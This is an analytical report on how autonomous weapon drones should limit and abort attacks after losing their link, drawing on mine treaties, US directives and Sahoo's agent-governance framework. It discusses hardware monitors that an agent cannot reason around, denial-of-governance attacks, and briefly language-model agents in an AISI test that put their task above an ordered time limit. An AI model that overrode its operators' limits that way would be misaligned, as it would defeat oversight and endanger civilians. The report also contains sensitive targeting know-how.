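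Enforcing a time window requires only a clock, and even a cheap quartz clock drifts by no more than a few seconds a day. The weapon should use its own clock, since spoofing can also falsify time signals. It should also treat a power cut as the end of the window, because otherwise a drone that restarts in flight might get another full window. A careless commander can still make the limit useless by setting a two-hour window for a ten-minute flight.

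A limit on target class is the weakest kind, because it works only if the software identifies targets correctly. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, explains that American autonomous weapons compare a possible target with a library of approved ones and don't attack without a match. The limit applies to the label the software assigns, so a farm lorry mislabelled as a missile launcher could still be attacked.

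Commanders can reduce the problem by choosing the target class carefully. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Software can more easily tell an enemy submarine from a merchant ship than an army utility truck from a similar truck carrying fleeing civilians. A tank also normally remains a military object between launch and impact, whereas a civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed may stop being a lawful target when they get out.

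The American CAPTOR, a torpedo mine fielded in 1979, had an unusually dependable limit on the class of target it would attack. It sat anchored in deep water, listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, considers the risk of a wrong attack extremely low. Much of that safety came from the mine's location, since there was no civilian traffic at that depth and friendly submarines knew which areas to avoid.

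### Circuits and instructions

The strength of a limit depends on what enforces it. When "No attacks after 14:10" is a sentence in a language model's orders, it holds only if the model reads the time correctly and, unlike some agents in the AISI test, gives the limit priority over its task.

A write-protected setting in the drone's software would be stronger, and a separate timer that cuts power to the warhead's firing circuit at 14:10 would be better still. If the timer takes no input from the agent, the agent can't extend the window through a misunderstanding or its own reasoning.

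Separate hardware helps most with limits that need little perception. A timer or counter fits in a tiny circuit. An area limit also needs its own source of position data. A limit on target class needs a second recognition model, which brings all the difficulties of checking one model with another.

Limits that rely on the same sensor can also fail together. If one satellite receiver supplies both position and time, a single spoofed signal can defeat the geographic limit and the time limit.

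### Enforcing an area without satellite navigation

A drone that has lost satellite navigation can estimate its position from its speed, heading and measured accelerations. Small errors in these add up, so the position error grows with distance. Suppose that it never exceeds 2% of the distance flown, and that the drone may attack only within 500 m of the centre line of a zone. After 20 km:

position error: 20,000 m × 2% = 400 m

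distance from the centre line that is surely inside: 500 m − 400 m = 100 m

The zone is still 1,000 m wide on the map, but the monitor can confirm that the drone is inside it only when the drone's estimated position is in the middle 200 m, within 100 m of the centre line. If the estimate is 150 m from the centre line, the drone could be 550 m away and outside the zone. The distance the drone needs to stop or turn must also be subtracted from the 100 m.

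| Distance flown | Largest position error | Surely inside, on either side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 100 m | 400 m |
| 10 km | 200 m | 300 m |
| 20 km | 400 m | 100 m |
| 25 km | 500 m | 0 m |
| 160 km | 3,200 m | None |

After 25 km of flight, the monitor has no usable margin and should forbid every attack. On a 160 km flight, the zone would have to extend 3.3 km on either side of the line to leave the same 100 m margin, which would permit attacks across a strip 6.6 km wide. If the monitor instead ignored the position error and accepted any estimate within 500 m of the line, it could allow an attack 900 m from the line after 20 km.

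The calculation assumes that the error never exceeds 2%. If engineers know only the typical error, they can't guarantee that a drone is inside the zone, wherever it appears to be. For instance, if the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 400 m, a drone that appears to be exactly on the centre line is outside the zone about one time in five.

Visual navigation with a stored map keeps the error from building up. Each correct match replaces the accumulated error with the much smaller error of the match itself. Suppose that a match is accurate to 30 m and the drone gets one every 2 km. Just before the next match, the error is at most:

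30 m + (2,000 m × 2%) = 70 m

That leaves 430 m on either side of the line, whether the drone has flown 20 km or 160 km. Both figures are assumptions, and the real ones would depend heavily on the terrain and the weather. Over snow, open water or uniform fields, the drone may fly a long way without a match, and after 10 km without one the error would be back up to 230 m.

A wrong match is more dangerous than a missing one because it can put the drone's estimated position kilometres from its true position while the monitor still uses an error estimate of 70 m. The monitor can catch many such mistakes by comparing each match with the position estimated from speed and heading. If that estimate can have drifted by only 40 m since the last match, a new match 3 km away from it is almost certainly wrong, unless the previous match was wrong.

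The distance flown doesn't limit the position error that spoofing can cause. A false signal could make a drone's estimated position wrong by 3 km after a 1 km flight, and the area limit would then apply to the wrong piece of ground. A comparison with other sensors should reveal a sudden jump of that size, but a small shift could stay within the margin the monitor allows for drift. A drone that ignores satellite signals avoids the problem, but it then depends on frequent visual matches or has very little range. The ICRC counts spoofing among the reasons why autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, and area limits seem especially vulnerable to it.

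### What mines show about time limits

Mines operate without a communications link, and for more than a century treaties have required some of them to have built-in limits. A Hague convention of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed. These rules in effect limit time, area and number of attacks. The one-hour rule is especially relevant to drones because the hour starts when control ends, not at launch.

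There is little evidence of how well the rule worked. According to a legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. It covers only mines that explode on contact, although it has influenced customary law on sea mines more generally.

Modern rules for land mines include failure rates. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), which belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets two standards for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery deliver:

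- no more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days;
- no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

To meet the 120-day standard, each mine needs a backup called self-deactivation, in which an essential component such as a battery runs out permanently. Of 10,000 mines that meet the standards, up to 1,000 could survive the first month and up to 10 could still work after four months. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its standard, the backup has to disable 99% of the remaining mines.

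Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standards unless they lie in a marked, fenced area that military personnel monitor. An army may therefore leave such mines unwatched only if they expire by themselves. An army that replaces a drone's remote monitor with a time limit would similarly be relying on automatic expiry instead of human monitoring.

The protocol does not hold all mines to the same expiry rules. States could postpone compliance for existing mines by up to nine years, and a 2004 declaration by Belarus, listed in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, cites this clause. Anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance need an expiry mechanism only "to the extent feasible", with no maximum failure rate. A coordinator's report published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, shows that states later failed to agree on how long mines other than anti-personnel mines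 may stay active.

Self-destruct timers on mines can also be much less reliable in war than in tests. US forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon gave a failure rate of 0.01%, which would mean about 12 failures, and said that tests of almost 67,000 mines had left no live ones. But GAO reported in 2002 that a contractor had found 1,977 failed mines while clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait.

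| Basis of the estimate, as GAO reports it | Share of mines that failed |
|---|---|
| Pentagon programme office | 0.01% |
| Contractor's count in one sector, divided by all mines used | 1.7% |
| Army field manual | 2–5% |
| Army study of one anti-tank mine, short timer | Over 7% |
| The same mine, long timer | Over 10% |

The contractor's count is open to doubt. It includes 746 anti-tank mines of one type, but the Pentagon says it fired only 432 of that type. The Pentagon also complained that the auditors implied too high a failure rate by mistaking other unexploded ordnance for mines. However, the case against the official rate of 0.01% doesn't depend on the contractor, because the Army's own manual and study give rates at least 200 times as high.

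The M85, an Israeli cluster bomblet with a self-destruct fuse, shows a similar gap. Ynetnews reported the manufacturer's claim that fewer than 1% failed, but Norwegian People's Aid's *M85* (2007) put the rate in combat at around 10%. Norwegian People's Aid campaigns against cluster munitions, but it carried out the study with Norway's defence research establishment. When the group republished the study in 2025, it added that even a 1% failure rate would have left roughly 40,000 unexploded bomblets in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war.

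These rates are probably too pessimistic for a drone's timer, which only has to prevent an explosion. A mine's self-destruct mechanism has to cause one, often after a hard landing and days in the sand, and if a part breaks, the mine may stay live. If a drone's firing circuit works only while the timer supplies it with power, most broken parts will leave the warhead unarmed.

About 0.5% of American mines fail a self-test on arming and destroy themselves immediately. The timers on the rest run out after 80 to 100% of the set time, so a four-hour mine may explode after as little as 3 hours and 12 minutes. A drone's timer could have a similar safety margin.

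An army could therefore hope for a timer failure rate well below 2%, but the gap between tests and combat suggests that it should measure the rate on drones that have been exposed to cold, rough handling and jamming. If it launched 10,000 drones and 2% of the timers failed, 200 drones would have no working time limit.

### When the situation changes after launch

The main objection to limits fixed at launch is that circumstances can change while the drone is in the air. Civilians may arrive or a ceasefire may begin, and nobody can call the drone back. Defenders of such limits reply that little can change if the time window is short and the area small.

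How convincing this is depends on how much time has passed. Suppose that an operator checks that a circular zone with a radius of 500 m is free of civilians and then loses the link. A car could still drive in from outside at 50 kilometres per hour. To rule that out, the operator would have had to check a larger circle:

radius to check = radius of the zone + speed of the car × time since the last look

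| Time since the last look | How far a car can travel | Area the operator would have had to check |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 350 m | 2.3 km² |
| 3 minutes | 2.5 km | 28 km² |
| 96 minutes | 80 km | About 20,000 km² |

An operator might be able to survey 2.3 km² with a good camera, but 28 km² would probably take several aircraft. Relying on such a survey is reasonable for a drone that loses its link on the final approach, but close to worthless for a long flight through populated country.

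The calculation also leaves out people who are already in the zone. Someone can step out of a building within seconds, and the ICRC notes that a soldier can become a protected person just as quickly, for instance by surrendering. No practical time window is short enough to rule out such changes. Choosing an empty place helps more than shortening the window, which is why a CAPTOR could wait in deep water with so little risk. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons restricted to situations without civilians, as well as limits on duration, area and number of strikes.

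Small areas also make a weapon less effective, because targets can move out of them. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s was built to search everywhere its target could have sailed at full speed since launch. A ship at 30 knots (about 55 km/h) could be anywhere within 27.5 km after half an hour, an area of almost 2,400 km². Doubling the flight time would quadruple that area. Short windows and small areas therefore suit targets that are nearby or stationary. Against a distant moving target, a commander has to either approve a zone too large to vouch for or accept that the drone will often find nothing.

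The US military faced this choice with LOCAAS, a small weapon developed after the Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles (110 km), search a box of 62 square miles (160 km²) and attack anything that matched its target library. Fuel alone would have been a poor limit, because the weapon had more fuel left when the target was closer and could then search a larger area. According to Work, LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

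Work still argues against requiring a human who can intervene at every step. His example is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, each of which can pick out a vehicle to attack. They strike within seconds, and supervising them would take 40 operators. He warns that such a requirement could push commanders towards less precise weapons. The argument is persuasive when the attack lasts a few seconds, covers about 460 by 150 metres, and follows a human's choice of the target group. It doesn't justify an hour-long search, as Work's own account of LOCAAS suggests. The ICRC favours a treaty requiring effective human supervision, but it largely agrees with Work about what makes unsupervised attacks dangerous. It says that changes in the situation become more likely and more serious as the area and duration increase.

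A ceasefire is a harder case than a passing car, because it rules out every attack, however empty the zone. If the parties announce the time in advance, operators can set each window to close before then. If the ceasefire comes suddenly, some drones will already be in the air without a link:

drones still able to attack = launches per hour × length of the window in hours

At 100 launches an hour, 96-minute windows would leave up to 160 drones able to attack when the ceasefire began, and three-minute windows would leave about 5. With the longer windows, an attack could still come more than an hour and a half into the ceasefire.

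## When should an agent abort, and what does aborting cost?

There may be good reason for a drone not to attack even when it is inside its permitted area and time window and facing a permitted class of target. Its position estimate may have become doubtful, or it may have been out of contact for an hour. A default-to-abort rule forbids the attack in such cases. Designers who write one have to decide what counts as doubt and what the drone does instead of attacking. They also have to accept that a drone that aborts easily will abandon some good attacks.

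### What sets off an abort

| Trigger | What the onboard system checks | A likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Missed heartbeat | Time since the operator's last regular signal | A building blocks the signal for a few seconds |
| Expired authorisation | Time since a human approved the attack | A headwind makes the drone late |
| Monitor alarm | Whether the monitor has vetoed an action | Dirt on the lens |
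| Uncertain position or target | Whether the error estimate or confidence score is within its limit | Snow hides the landmarks |

A heartbeat is a short message that two devices exchange at regular intervals to show that the link still works. *DesCert* (2022), a study of designing drone software for certification, gives example rules. After 3 seconds without a heartbeat, the drone flies to a preset rally point and tries for 5 seconds to reconnect. If that fails, it returns to its launch site. After 3 seconds without satellite navigation, it hovers for 5 seconds, then returns to its last completed waypoint using only inertial sensors, lands there and reports its location. The drone counts how often it loses the link and ends the mission at the third loss, because by then the link is too unreliable.

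The timer's length should depend on how much of the flight is left. US Air Force instructions for the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone, allow 15 seconds without a signal, and a proposal for large civil aircraft allows 30 seconds near an airport. The FPV drone in the earlier example reaches its target 25 seconds after losing its signal, so a 30-second timer would not go off before then. A 3-second timer would, but it would also go off whenever a tree blocked the signal for four seconds.

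Loss of communications is sometimes planned. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) advises that uncrewed systems should be able to distinguish a planned loss from an unexpected one. Otherwise, a drone that aborts when it loses its link would abort every mission flown under radio silence.

An abort also has to come early enough to change the outcome. A drone with a turning radius of 40 metres must start turning about 35 metres before the target to pass 20 metres to one side of it. After that point, the only useful action is to disarm the warhead.

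### No safe state suits every weapon

The US Department of Defense guide defines a safe state as one in which the system poses an acceptable risk, given what it is doing and where. By this definition, an armed weapon is unsafe in a depot but safe during an attack, "except to the enemy". The usual options after an abort are returning to a preset point, loitering until contact resumes, landing, or disarming the warhead.

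Civil designers choose according to what still works. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) proposes this ladder:

- hover if an outside service fails temporarily;
- return to base if communications fail for good but the drone can still navigate;
- make an emergency landing if it can't navigate but can still control its path;
- stop the engines and open a parachute if it can neither fly on nor land safely.

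Many small drones can't return if a jammer blocks satellite navigation as well as the control link. The autopilot on *UB-ANC Drone* (2015), a research platform for airborne networks, needs a satellite fix to return after a lost heartbeat signal, but not to land. *There's No Place Like Home* (2018) describes a drone that can return without satellite navigation by using a camera to retrace its outward route. But if the control or navigation data arrive too late, its safety software hands the aircraft to a manual pilot, who can't take over without a link.

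For armed platforms, every option has a drawback:

| Platform | Return | Loiter | Land or stop | Disarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way munition | It may lack the fuel, and it brings a live warhead home | It crashes when the battery runs out | It leaves explosives for someone to find | It still crashes |
| Interceptor defending a town | The incoming weapon gets through | The same, unless contact resumes within seconds | The incoming weapon gets through | The incoming weapon gets through |
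| Armed ground vehicle | It may hit people or obstacles on the way | It waits in the open | It may block a road or fall into enemy hands | It cannot defend itself |

For a one-way munition, the least bad choice is probably to disarm and then crash in an empty area chosen before launch. The guide lists crashing in a safe zone among the possible responses to a lost command link.

Aborting is easier for a ground vehicle because it can stop without falling. The guide describes one that lost its command signal and withdrew to a preset point at reduced speed, using sensors to avoid obstacles behind it. It also describes an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat entered its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative, but the switch would need a working link.

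The interceptor is the hardest case, because people may die if it does nothing. US Air Force doctrine treats self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement, but special instructions normally determine whether this extends to defending others. That doctrine concerns friendly forces in general, not machines acting alone. But an interceptor without a link can't receive new instructions, so its orders would have to state in advance whom it may protect and against what.

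### How sure is sure enough?

Being more likely right than wrong is not enough to justify an attack. Let B be the benefit of a correct strike, C the harm of a wrong one, and p the probability that the target is right. If aborting is worth zero:

expected value of attacking = p × B − (1 − p) × C

The agent should attack only if this is above zero, so that p × B is larger than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives the threshold:

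attack only if p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%.

| Harm of a wrong strike, compared with the benefit of a correct one | Attack threshold |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times | 83.3% |
| 20 times | 95.2% |
| 100 times | 99.0% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% |

An agent that always attacked exactly at the 95.2% threshold would make one wrong strike for every 20 correct ones. Setting C at 20 times B means treating the harm from that one wrong strike as equal to the benefit of the 20 correct ones.

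The zero for aborting is reasonable when the only consequence is a missed lorry. It is wrong for the interceptor. If A is the harm done when a real threat gets through, aborting has an expected cost of p × A, and the threshold becomes:

attack only if p > C ÷ (A + B + C)

With B at 1, C at 20 and A at 19, the confidence required to fire falls from 95% to 50%. An interceptor may therefore be justified in firing on evidence that would be far too weak for a drone attacking lorries.

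A dangerous abort also lowers the threshold. If every abort does harm D, because the drone falls with a live warhead, the threshold becomes (C − D) ÷ (B + C), and with D at 2 it drops to 86%. Applying this formula literally would reward a manufacturer for leaving out the disarming device, since its drone could then attack on weaker evidence. An army would do better to require a decent safe state first and then calculate the threshold as if aborting did no harm.

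### Who sets the values, and whether to trust the score

B is the value of destroying a lorry, and C is the harm of killing the passengers of a bus. No sensor measures either of them. The agent shouldn't set them, because it could then justify almost any attack. A manufacturer has a commercial interest in a high hit rate, and a commander knows what the target is worth that day but may be under pressure to overstate it. With C at 20, doubling B from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from 95.2% to 90.9%.

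A higher authority could set a minimum C for each area and the commander could set B for each mission, with both values recorded before launch. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a governance framework for military AI agents, divides related choices similarly. In it, procurement agencies set the standards that an agent must meet before deployment, and commanders set a budget for irreversible actions on each mission.

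The formula also needs the true value of p, and the agent has only a confidence score. Suppose the score is 96%, just above the threshold, and B is 1 and C is 20. Over 100 such attacks:

- if the agent is right 96 times, the total is 96 − (4 × 20) = 16;
- if it is right only 90 times, the total is 90 − (10 × 20) = −110.

An error of six percentage points turns a small gain into a loss almost seven times as large. The "military" truck label that was right only half the time in a town would lead to a far larger loss.

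The Department of Defense guide recommends setting confidence boundaries and rejecting any output that falls outside them, which passes the decision back to a human. It also warns that it is hard to understand how learning models will react when the data shift. Without a link, the agent has to abort when an output is rejected. An army could add a margin by requiring a score of 99% where the calculation gives 95%. The agent would then abort more good attacks, and the margin wouldn't help when the model gave a score of 99% to a farm lorry it had misidentified as a missile launcher.

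### If link loss always means abort, a jammer disarms the weapon

An enemy who knows that a drone aborts without a link can jam it instead of shooting it down, and one jammer can stop many drones. This is a serious objection to aborting, and jamming is why some drones in Ukraine continue their attacks after losing the signal.

The public sources cited here give no battlefield rate for link loss, so suppose that 70 of every 100 sorties lose the link at some point. Under a strict rule that makes those drones abort, only 30 attacks go ahead. To get 100 attacks, an army would have to launch 333 drones instead of 100. At $5,000 each, roughly the price of a Hornet, the extra 233 would cost about $1.2 million if none of the aborted drones came back. If half of them came back reusable, the extra cost would be just under $600,000.

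One reply is that a drone should abort only if it would have to choose a new target itself. If it loses its link after a human has picked a vehicle, it may continue towards that vehicle. Suppose that 50 of the 70 drones lose the link after a human has chosen the target and the other 20 lose it before, and that 10 of the 50 would take more than a minute to arrive.

| Rule after link loss | Attacks per 100 launches | Launches needed for 100 attacks |
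|---|---|---|
| Never abort | 100 | 100 |
| Always abort | 30 | 333 |
| Abort unless a human has already chosen the target | 80 | 125 |
| The same, but the choice expires after one minute | 70 | 143 |

The milder rule looks like a good trade-off because it recovers most of the lost attacks, and the 20 it still stops are those in which no human has seen the target.

But the enemy can respond by jamming earlier. If all 70 drones lose the link before anyone has chosen a target, the milder rule leaves the same 30 attacks as the strict one. Jamming earlier means covering more ground, which takes a more powerful transmitter that is easier to find and attack. The milder rule therefore helps most on short flights in which the operator picks the target early, and hardly at all when a drone flies 160 km to search an area.

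Never aborting also has a weakness, because the enemy can take away the operator's veto by jamming the link. If friendly troops moved into the area, a jammer could keep the recall order from reaching the agent.

Sahoo uses the term "denial-of-governance" for attacks that trigger an agent's safety restrictions to make it less useful. As defences, Sahoo suggests varying the thresholds at random within approved ranges, keeping their exact values secret and testing agents against such attacks. Secrecy may help against an enemy who feeds the agent false data, but it does little against jamming, because an enemy who doesn't know the time limit can leave the jammer on.

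### Letting an approval run out

The Department of Defense guide combines both parts of the milder rule. If communications fail unexpectedly, a weapon should not select and engage targets that a human operator hasn't already selected, and earlier approvals should expire after a time suited to the mission. The 1907 rule that drifting mines must become harmless within an hour of their layer losing control of them rests on the same idea.

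The attack threshold gives a way to work out how long an approval should last. Suppose that an operator is 99% sure of a parked military vehicle when the link fails. Such vehicles stay for an average time T and are equally likely to leave at any moment. If the vehicle leaves, suppose pessimistically that the drone will mistake something else for it. The probability of being right after a time t is then:

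p = 99% × e^(−t/T)

This falls to the 95.2% threshold when t is about 0.039 × T. If vehicles stay for an hour on average, the approval should last about 2.3 minutes. If they stay for a day, it could last about 56 minutes. For a bridge, something else would set the limit, such as the traffic on it. The approval could reasonably last longer if the drone keeps the vehicle in view, because the lock is evidence that the target hasn't changed.

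An approval can also expire in stages. For the first two minutes, the drone might be free to attack the chosen vehicle. For the next eight, it could attack only a fixed structure that the operator had also approved, and after that it would disarm and enter its safe state. Stages reduce the loss from a brief interruption, but each one adds a rule to test and a timer that has to work.

### A score that falls with time since contact

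Sahoo builds gradual restriction into a whole framework. Its central measure, the Control Quality Score, combines six measures, each running from 0 for no control to 1 for full control. The score is the lowest of the six. Link loss affects them very differently:

| Measure | What it tracks | Can an aircraft compute it without an operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Whether the agent understood what the operator meant | No, it can only keep the last value |
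| Correction | How much of an intended change in behaviour a correction produces | No, because no corrections arrive |
| Belief | The largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on key assessments | No, the operator's view goes out of date |
| Irreversible actions | How much of the agent's budget for them remains | Yes |
| Contact | Time since the last successful check-in | Yes |
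| Swarm | The share of agents that answer test commands and follow their last orders | Only if the drones can still reach one another and one can issue the tests |

The contact measure is:

1 − (time since last contact ÷ longest permitted gap)

Sahoo doesn't fix the longest permitted gap. If it is 60 minutes, and the other five measures stay high, loss of contact alone moves the agent through all five levels of the framework:

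| Minutes without contact | Score | Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Above 0.8 | Normal operations | Continue the mission |
| 12 to 24 | 0.8 to 0.6 | Elevated monitoring | Continue, with more frequent check-ins |
| 24 to 36 | 0.6 to 0.4 | Restricted autonomy | Take only reversible actions |
| 36 to 48 | 0.4 to 0.2 | Minimal autonomy | Protect itself and hold position |
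| Over 48 | Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return, hold position or power down |

Taking the lowest measure matters because with an average, an agent with no contact and perfect marks on the other five measures would score 0.83 and stay in normal operations indefinitely.

A strike can't be undone, so permission to attack would end after 24 minutes without contact. At 100 km/h, a drone could attack only within 40 km of where it last had contact. Permission may end sooner, because a separate rule in Sahoo's appendix limits an agent to reversible actions as soon as it misses a scheduled check-in. With check-ins every 15 minutes, the drone would lose permission to attack no more than 15 minutes after losing the link.

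For an FPV drone 25 seconds from its target, the contact measure falls only to 0.993, so the framework hardly affects the drone. A commander could also allow an attack at the end of a 96-minute silent flight by setting the longest gap to four hours and scheduling no check-ins on the way. The authority that sets these values therefore decides most of what the framework permits.

Measures that need an operator are harder to handle when the link is lost. If the onboard system keeps their last values, the agent may score well on interpretation and belief long after its picture of the battlefield has become inaccurate. If the system counts them as zero, every link loss triggers the safe state, so a jammer can force an abort simply by cutting the link. Keeping the last values and relying on the contact measure, which falls as time passes without a link, seems the better compromise, though elapsed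 time is a crude proxy for what the agent has come to believe.

Sahoo wants the restrictions enforced outside the agent, so that the agent can't reason its way around them. Below 0.4, the governance software removes tools from the agent instead of advising it not to use them. On an aircraft without a link, that software would have to run on board and be as separate from the agent as any onboard monitor needs to be.

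Nobody has yet shown that the score works, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration against real data. Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight unarmed surveillance drones watch a river crossing. Three of them receive false sensor data and conclude that a valuable target is near, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells all eight to disregard the target, but one moves only 40% of its sensor time away from it, and the score falls to 0.58. The commander then resets that drone's contested beliefs, and by minute 45 the score has risen to 0.86. This recovery depends on orders that the commander sends over a working link.

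### What civil lost-link procedures have achieved

Civil aviation has had to decide what an aircraft should do when its remote pilot disappears, though without a half-finished attack to worry about. Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, describe the usual sequence for large uncrewed aircraft:

1. The aircraft waits for a set time before it declares the link lost. A 2020 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization proposed 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles (56 km) of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere.
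2. It changes its transponder code to 7400, which tells air traffic control what has happened.
3. It generally stays on its current route for a while, so that controllers can move other aircraft out of the way.
4. It then follows a preset route and lands.

Civil lost-link procedures aim mainly to keep the aircraft predictable. After one simulation, the FAA suggested that controllers should be told of a lost link within two minutes, and that the aircraft should not turn until at least four minutes after they receive its route. Participants in another FAA simulation rated the lost-link procedures as effective. A military drone can also use a timer and a preset route, but over enemy territory it would be too risky to broadcast that it has lost its link and fly straight for several minutes.

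A predictable procedure can still be a poor one. Sakakeeny and colleagues at NASA simulated 99 flights into a Texas cargo airport among some 4,700 recorded flights. They counted how many aircraft each simulated flight came too close to if nobody moved aside. On the route from the south-east, the median was 7 if the aircraft kept to its flight plan and 8 if it followed the standard procedure, which took it directly over one of the world's busiest airports. A detour around the busy area reduced the median to 4. From the south-west and north-east, the standard procedure lowered the median from 6 to 4.

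The accidents described here mostly involved military and other government aircraft, and in several of them a preset plan went wrong. According to a US Department of Defense accident summary, an MQ-9 drone lost its downlink soon after one crew handed it to another. The new crew couldn't upload its own emergency route, so the aircraft followed the old one, away from the airfield. It didn't have enough fuel to complete that route and crashed 2 hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed.

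A similar aircraft on patrol along the Mexican border was supposed to fly to a safe holding area if it lost contact. Warwick reports that it came down elsewhere and that investigators were trying to find out why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US transport accident investigator to the agency that operated the border drones, addressed flaws in the system's design, operation and safety management.

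An Army Shadow drone lost contact soon after its launch in Arizona in January 2017. Soldiers searched nearby and concluded that it had probably broken up. According to Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US*, it had flown about 1,000 km outside the Army's control. Fortune (2017) put its normal range at 77 miles (124 km) and reported that a hiker found it in a Colorado tree ten days later. Under the Air Force instructions for the Shadow, it would have circled a fixed point and, after an hour without contact, stopped its engine and come down by parachute.

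Consumer drones may have a similar problem with outdated plans. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) attributes many fly-aways to owners taking off before the drone has saved its new home position, so that "return to home" sends it towards the old one. This evidence is weak because it comes from online discussion threads.

None of this shows how often lost-link procedures fail. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Reports* treat the loss of a safety-critical link as an anomaly if it affects the flight but isn't serious enough to be an accident or incident. Operators file a report only after an anomaly, according to the FAA user guide, so the reports don't include the number of uneventful flights, which is needed to calculate a rate.

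Regaining the link can be dangerous too. A US Air Force investigation describes an MQ-9 that lost its uplink as it touched down and automatically took off again to retry the landing. The crew failed to check the throttle and pitch settings while the uplink was down. The aircraft stalled four seconds after the uplink returned, then hit the runway.

On an armed drone, the outdated setting could be an order to fire. The Department of Defense guide describes a drone that receives such an order just before losing the link, and recommends that the drone and its weapons default to the planned or expected state if contact resumes. It also suggests limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid. By the same reasoning, an expired approval should not take effect again when the link returns until the operator has looked at the target again.

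## What do military policy and law require when the link is lost?

Neither US policy nor the law of war requires a working link for an attack. The rules mostly govern what people decide before launch, and they are much less definite about what the weapon must do once contact ends. An army whose drones disarm themselves in doubtful cases may therefore be doing more than it has to.

### How the US directive changed

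The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The directive does not bind Ukraine's military, but its categories fit the drones in Ukraine fairly well.

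The first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected "in the event of degraded or lost communications". *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced it, has no such clause. It mentions degraded communications only in its glossary, which lists them with jamming and spoofing as causes of failure. The 2012 glossary also listed degraded communications, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

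| Question | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| What if communications fail? | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select and engage new targets | No specific rule |
| What limits an engagement? | The time that the commander and operator intend | That time, the intended area and other relevant constraints |
| What if the weapon cannot keep to the limits? | It must terminate or "seek" operator input before continuing | It must terminate or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
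| How certain must the military be? | Testing and training "will ensure" this | Testing and training will give "sufficient confidence" |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters most when there is no link. A drone that transmits a question into a jammed channel has sought input but not obtained it, so under the 2023 wording it can only terminate the engagement. The drafters may not have intended a difference, since the 2012 text also required the input to come before the weapon continued.

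Under either text, however, a weapon must stop if it cannot keep to its limits; losing contact alone does not require it to stop. A drone that loses its link two minutes into a 20-minute window may still attack during the remaining 18 if it stays within its other limits. A commander who intends an engagement to last up to two hours could authorise the 96-minute silent flight in the earlier example. The directive sets no maximum duration or area.

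### Which weapons need a special review

Deleting the lost-communications clause loosened the policy less than it might seem, because the clause was only a condition for approval through the ordinary procurement process. A weapon that failed it could still go to three senior officials for special approval, so the clause never banned attacks without a link.

The 2023 text has much the same effect through a different rule. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids the special review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to operate as an autonomous weapon. A drone that waits for an operator's choice while the link works, but searches for its own target when the link fails, has such a mode. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

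The table applies the 2023 categories to several drones, assuming that the US military wanted to buy them and had not already approved a similar weapon:

| Weapon | Category | Special review? |
|---|---|---|
| An FPV drone that keeps following a vehicle its operator marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone that may attack any truck in one convoy an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone that searches a grid square for supply trucks | Autonomous | Yes |
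| A drone that needs an operator's choice, but searches alone after link loss | Autonomous | Yes |
| A supervised interceptor that protects a staffed base from incoming drones | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

The first drone stays in the same category when it loses its link, because the operator chose the target beforehand. The definition expressly includes terminal guidance towards a selected target and "fire and forget" missiles, which need no link after launch.

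The second and third drones differ because a specific target group has to be a particular set of objects, such as one formation of tanks, rather than a type of object, such as a model of tank. A drone ordered to attack any supply truck is therefore autonomous even if it is allowed to search only one square kilometre.

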